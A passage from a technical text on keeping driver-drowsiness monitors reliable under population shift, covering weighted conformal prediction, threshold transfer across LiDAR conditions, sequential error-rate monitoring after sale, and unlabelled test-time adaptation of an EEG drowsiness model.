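The 90% is also an average over the population. *CHOIR* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used such sets to predict how badly drivers were injured in 4.04 million Texas crashes. With one threshold for everyone, the sets included the recorded injury level 90% of the time overall, but for drivers who weren't wearing seat belts, one model's sets included it only 37% of the time. With separate thresholds for four groups, the rate was between 89.8% and 90.7% for every model in every group. However, the predictions for motorcyclists and unbelted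 drivers became vague, with sets spanning 3.6 to 4.6 of the five injury levels. In an awake-or-drowsy monitor, the equivalent would be frequent abstention.

When groups differ this much, a change in their proportions changes the average. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for such a change by giving more weight to calibration drivers who resemble the new population. The weight is the density ratio

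w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

which compares how common the input x is in the new and old populations. The p-value becomes

p = (w(x) + the sum of w(x_i) over calibration drivers with s_i ≥ s) / (w(x) + the sum of w(x_i) over all calibration drivers).

If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary formula. Suppose that 80 of 100 calibration drivers are under 60, but only 40% of drivers in a new market are, and that nothing else differs. Each younger driver gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each older one gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted group is roughly as informative as 50 equally weighted drivers, according to the common measure (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

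The method needs labels for the calibration drivers but only unlabelled recordings of new drivers. If it uses the true density ratio, it restores the 90% guarantee for the new population under two conditions.

Weighting requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input that occurs in the new population must be possible in the old one. If nobody over 75 could have taken part in calibration, p_old(x) is zero for such drivers and the ratio is undefined. Groups that are very rare in the calibration data also cause problems. If one of 100 calibration drivers is over 75, compared with 20% of the new population, that driver gets a weight of 20. For a new driver over 75, the smallest possible p-value is then 20/(100 + 20), or about 0.17. Since this is above 10%, the system keeps both labels and abstains for everyone over 75, which is safe but leaves those drivers without predictions.

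The shift must be a covariate shift, meaning that the relation between input and label stays the same. Suppose that 30% of frames from a new market show an eye opening that meant drowsiness in the calibration population. The new drivers may be drowsy in those frames, or they may be awake and have narrower eyes. The unlabelled recordings could look the same in both cases, so the carmaker needs labels from at least some of the new drivers to determine which is true.

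The choice of x affects both conditions, and a choice that helps one often hurts the other. With full images, the relation is more likely to stay the same, but almost every driver is unique, so the populations barely overlap and the density ratio is hard to estimate. With eye opening alone, the populations overlap well, but the relation may change. The relation may also change with embeddings from a network that has discarded domain information. The old and new embeddings may overlap almost perfectly because the network has removed the features that would reveal the change.

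### Transferring a threshold between LiDAR conditions

A developer who has labels from the new setting can test an old threshold directly. Patel and Jung did this with four networks they trained to find cars in LiDAR data. They computed two uncertainty scores for each detected car. One rises when the networks' estimates of the car's position and size differ more, and the other when the networks' average confidence falls. The system rejects detections whose score is above a threshold.

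They chose each threshold with Learn then Test, a method that tries candidates on labelled data, starting with the strictest, and stops at the first one it can't show to be safe. With 95% probability, the chosen threshold keeps the average share of wrong detections among accepted ones below a set limit. This guarantee holds only for new data from the same distribution as the labelled data.

The researchers then used the same thresholds at a different distance, in different weather, or on a different dataset with that dataset's own detector. For each transfer, they calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections. The limit on that share holds if the whole interval is at or below the limit, and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise the result is undetermined.

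The table shows three transfers that failed at a 10% limit, with frames treated as independent. KITTI and nuScenes are public collections of road recordings. AUROC here measures how well the uncertainty score separates wrong detections from correct ones.

| Transfer | AUROC | Wrong detections before rejection | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.92 → 0.85 | 34% → 76% | no further change reported |
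| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | 0.84 → 0.86 | 33% → 42% | errors were spread differently over frames |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.75 → 0.91 | 35% → 55% | uncertainty scores were lower overall |

In the last two transfers, the threshold failed even though AUROC rose. The score separated correct and wrong detections better on KITTI, but its values were lower there, so the old threshold accepted about 25% of wrong detections, compared with 8% on nuScenes. A driver monitor could have the same problem if its uncertainty scores were generally lower for a new group of drivers. The threshold drift on manD, the driver-demand dataset, may have had similar causes, but the published results don't show this.

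Some transferred thresholds met a stricter limit of 1%, but they accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds chosen in the new condition did little better, with medians of up to 33%. A threshold that rejects everything would meet any limit, so the usefulness of a transferred threshold also depends on the share of correct predictions that the system keeps.

Counting recordings instead of frames removed all the failures and nearly all the successes. At a limit of 1%, the method needs at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it in the new condition. nuScenes had 150 recordings and KITTI had 45, so the evidence that thresholds fail after transfer is only suggestive. A carmaker that counted drivers instead would need at least as many drivers for each step, and more if the monitor made any errors.

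The method needs labels in both conditions. It guarantees the limit only in the condition where the developer chose the threshold. If the units are independent, it guarantees that the chance of a wrong verdict in the new condition is at most 2.5%.

When a threshold fails in one condition, the developer can choose a new one for that condition, but the system must then recognise the condition while running. The developer can instead use a common threshold that passes in every condition. A common threshold would avoid sorting drivers into groups, but the monitor would probably abstain more often for the groups on which it works well.

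### Tracking the error rate after sale

A carmaker may not know in advance which shift to test for. The method in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* by Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) tracks whether a system's expected error rate has risen above a limit ε, with no assumption about the kind of shift. It works like a series of bets that the limit no longer holds. The starting wealth is 1. After each labelled prediction, with z = 1 for an error and z = 0 for a correct answer, the method multiplies the wealth by

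1 + λ(z − ε),

where λ is the size of the bet. It raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ.

For example, let the limit be 10%, δ be 0.1 and λ be 2. Each correct prediction multiplies the wealth by 0.8 and each error multiplies it by 2.8. At an error rate of 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1, so wealth does not grow on average. At an error rate of 30%, wealth tends to grow and usually reaches the alarm level of 10 after about 15 labelled predictions. Timans and colleagues adjust λ using past errors so that wealth grows faster when the limit no longer holds.

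If the expected error rate never exceeds the limit, the chance of a false alarm is at most δ, however long the tracking lasts. This is stronger than a 10% false-alarm rate per check, which would make a false alarm almost certain eventually. If the error rate rises above the limit and stays there, the method will eventually detect it, but with no fixed deadline. The method also gives no assurance about future errors.

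In one experiment, the researchers tracked an outlier detector's errors while they gradually added photographs of house numbers to photographs of animals and vehicles. A simple running average of the errors reacted sooner than the betting method but gave too many false alarms. The betting method was the fastest of the methods that kept false alarms within the limit. The researchers found the same pattern in satellite images taken over several years and in data from ageing ship turbines.

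The method is hard to use for driver monitoring mainly because it needs the correct label after every decision, which a car on the road rarely has. Lane departures could serve as partial labels, but sleepy drivers don't always leave their lane, and alert drivers sometimes do.

The order of the labels also matters, because the limit applies to the expected error rate given everything seen so far. Suppose the monitor is always wrong about 5% of drivers and always right about the others. Its average error rate is 5%, but after a few frames from one of the difficult drivers, it is almost certain to be wrong about the next frame. With the bets above, starting from a wealth of 1, three errors in a row trigger an alarm. That alarm is correct for this driver but misleading about the fleet. Using one random frame from each driver would test the error rate across the fleet.

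Lamaakal and colleagues reduce the labelling by labelling only a random sample of recent inputs. From these labels they compute an upper bound on the error rate over the whole recent window, and the system switches to a fallback if the bound is too high. With 200 random labels, a simple bound of this kind is the observed error rate plus 8.7 percentage points, at 95% confidence for a single check. Their bound needs a wider margin because it has to hold at every check.

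This bound holds even when several frames come from the same driver, because random sampling makes the labelled frames representative of the window. But it applies only to the drivers in that window, not to future customers. The developer can also sample within each group of drivers so that the overall average doesn't hide a small group's results, but this requires enough labels for every group.

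### Adapting to each driver without labels

Retraining the eye-state networks on a new collection required labelled images. *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Jang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adapts to a new driver without labels from that person. It uses EEG recordings of brain activity, which vary strongly between people. Participants drove in a simulator that pushed the car out of its lane at random moments, and were labelled drowsy when they reacted slowly and alert when they reacted quickly.

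The researchers trained a small network on ten people and tested it on the eleventh, repeating this for each person. During the test, the system adapts after every three-second piece of EEG:

1. It keeps 16 recent pieces in memory and discards old or unreliable ones.
2. It adjusts the scale and offset of the signals inside the network to make the predictions on these pieces more confident. The averages and variances that the network uses to normalise its signals stay fixed.
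3. It updates a typical embedding for "alert" and another for "drowsy", using its own predictions as labels.
4. It classifies the new piece by comparing its embedding with the two typical ones.

Adaptation raised the average F1 score from 67.2% to 81.7%. The score rose for nine of the eleven people, in one case from 62.0% to 95.6%. If adaptation made no difference and their results were independent, nine or more would improve only about 3% of the time. The fourth participant's score fell from 69.0% to 64.5%, and the second participant's, already the lowest, fell from 29.5% to 28.3%.

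The method gives no guarantee for an individual driver, and the experiment can't rule out frequent harm. Adaptation worsened results for two of the eleven participants, which is consistent with it harming up to 47% of the population, at 95% confidence. The participants are also a selected group, since the data exclude sessions with fewer than 50 drowsy or 50 alert examples. Many real trips contain no drowsiness, so the system would have little data for learning how the driver looks when sleepy.

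Adaptation can make the system worse because it learns from its own predictions. If it gives an alert driver a 60% probability of being drowsy, making it more confident pushes that probability towards 100%. Six of the seven existing adaptation methods in the comparison did worse on average than the network with no adaptation, and one scored 6.5%. Jang and colleagues attribute much of this to recalculating the network's averages and variances from a few similar pieces of EEG.

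Adaptation can also weaken an OOD detector. Part of the training objective lowers the network's energy score, a common measure of novelty, on the new driver's signals. A gate that used this score would probably flag the driver less often after adaptation, even if the network's predictions had worsened, as they did for the second participant.

A carmaker could still calculate a valid p-value for each driver by running the same adaptation on every calibration driver and then comparing the scores, because the scores of drivers from the same population would again be exchangeable. But the p-value would measure only how unusual a driver is, so finding someone like the second participant would still require labels, such as the reaction times from the simulator.
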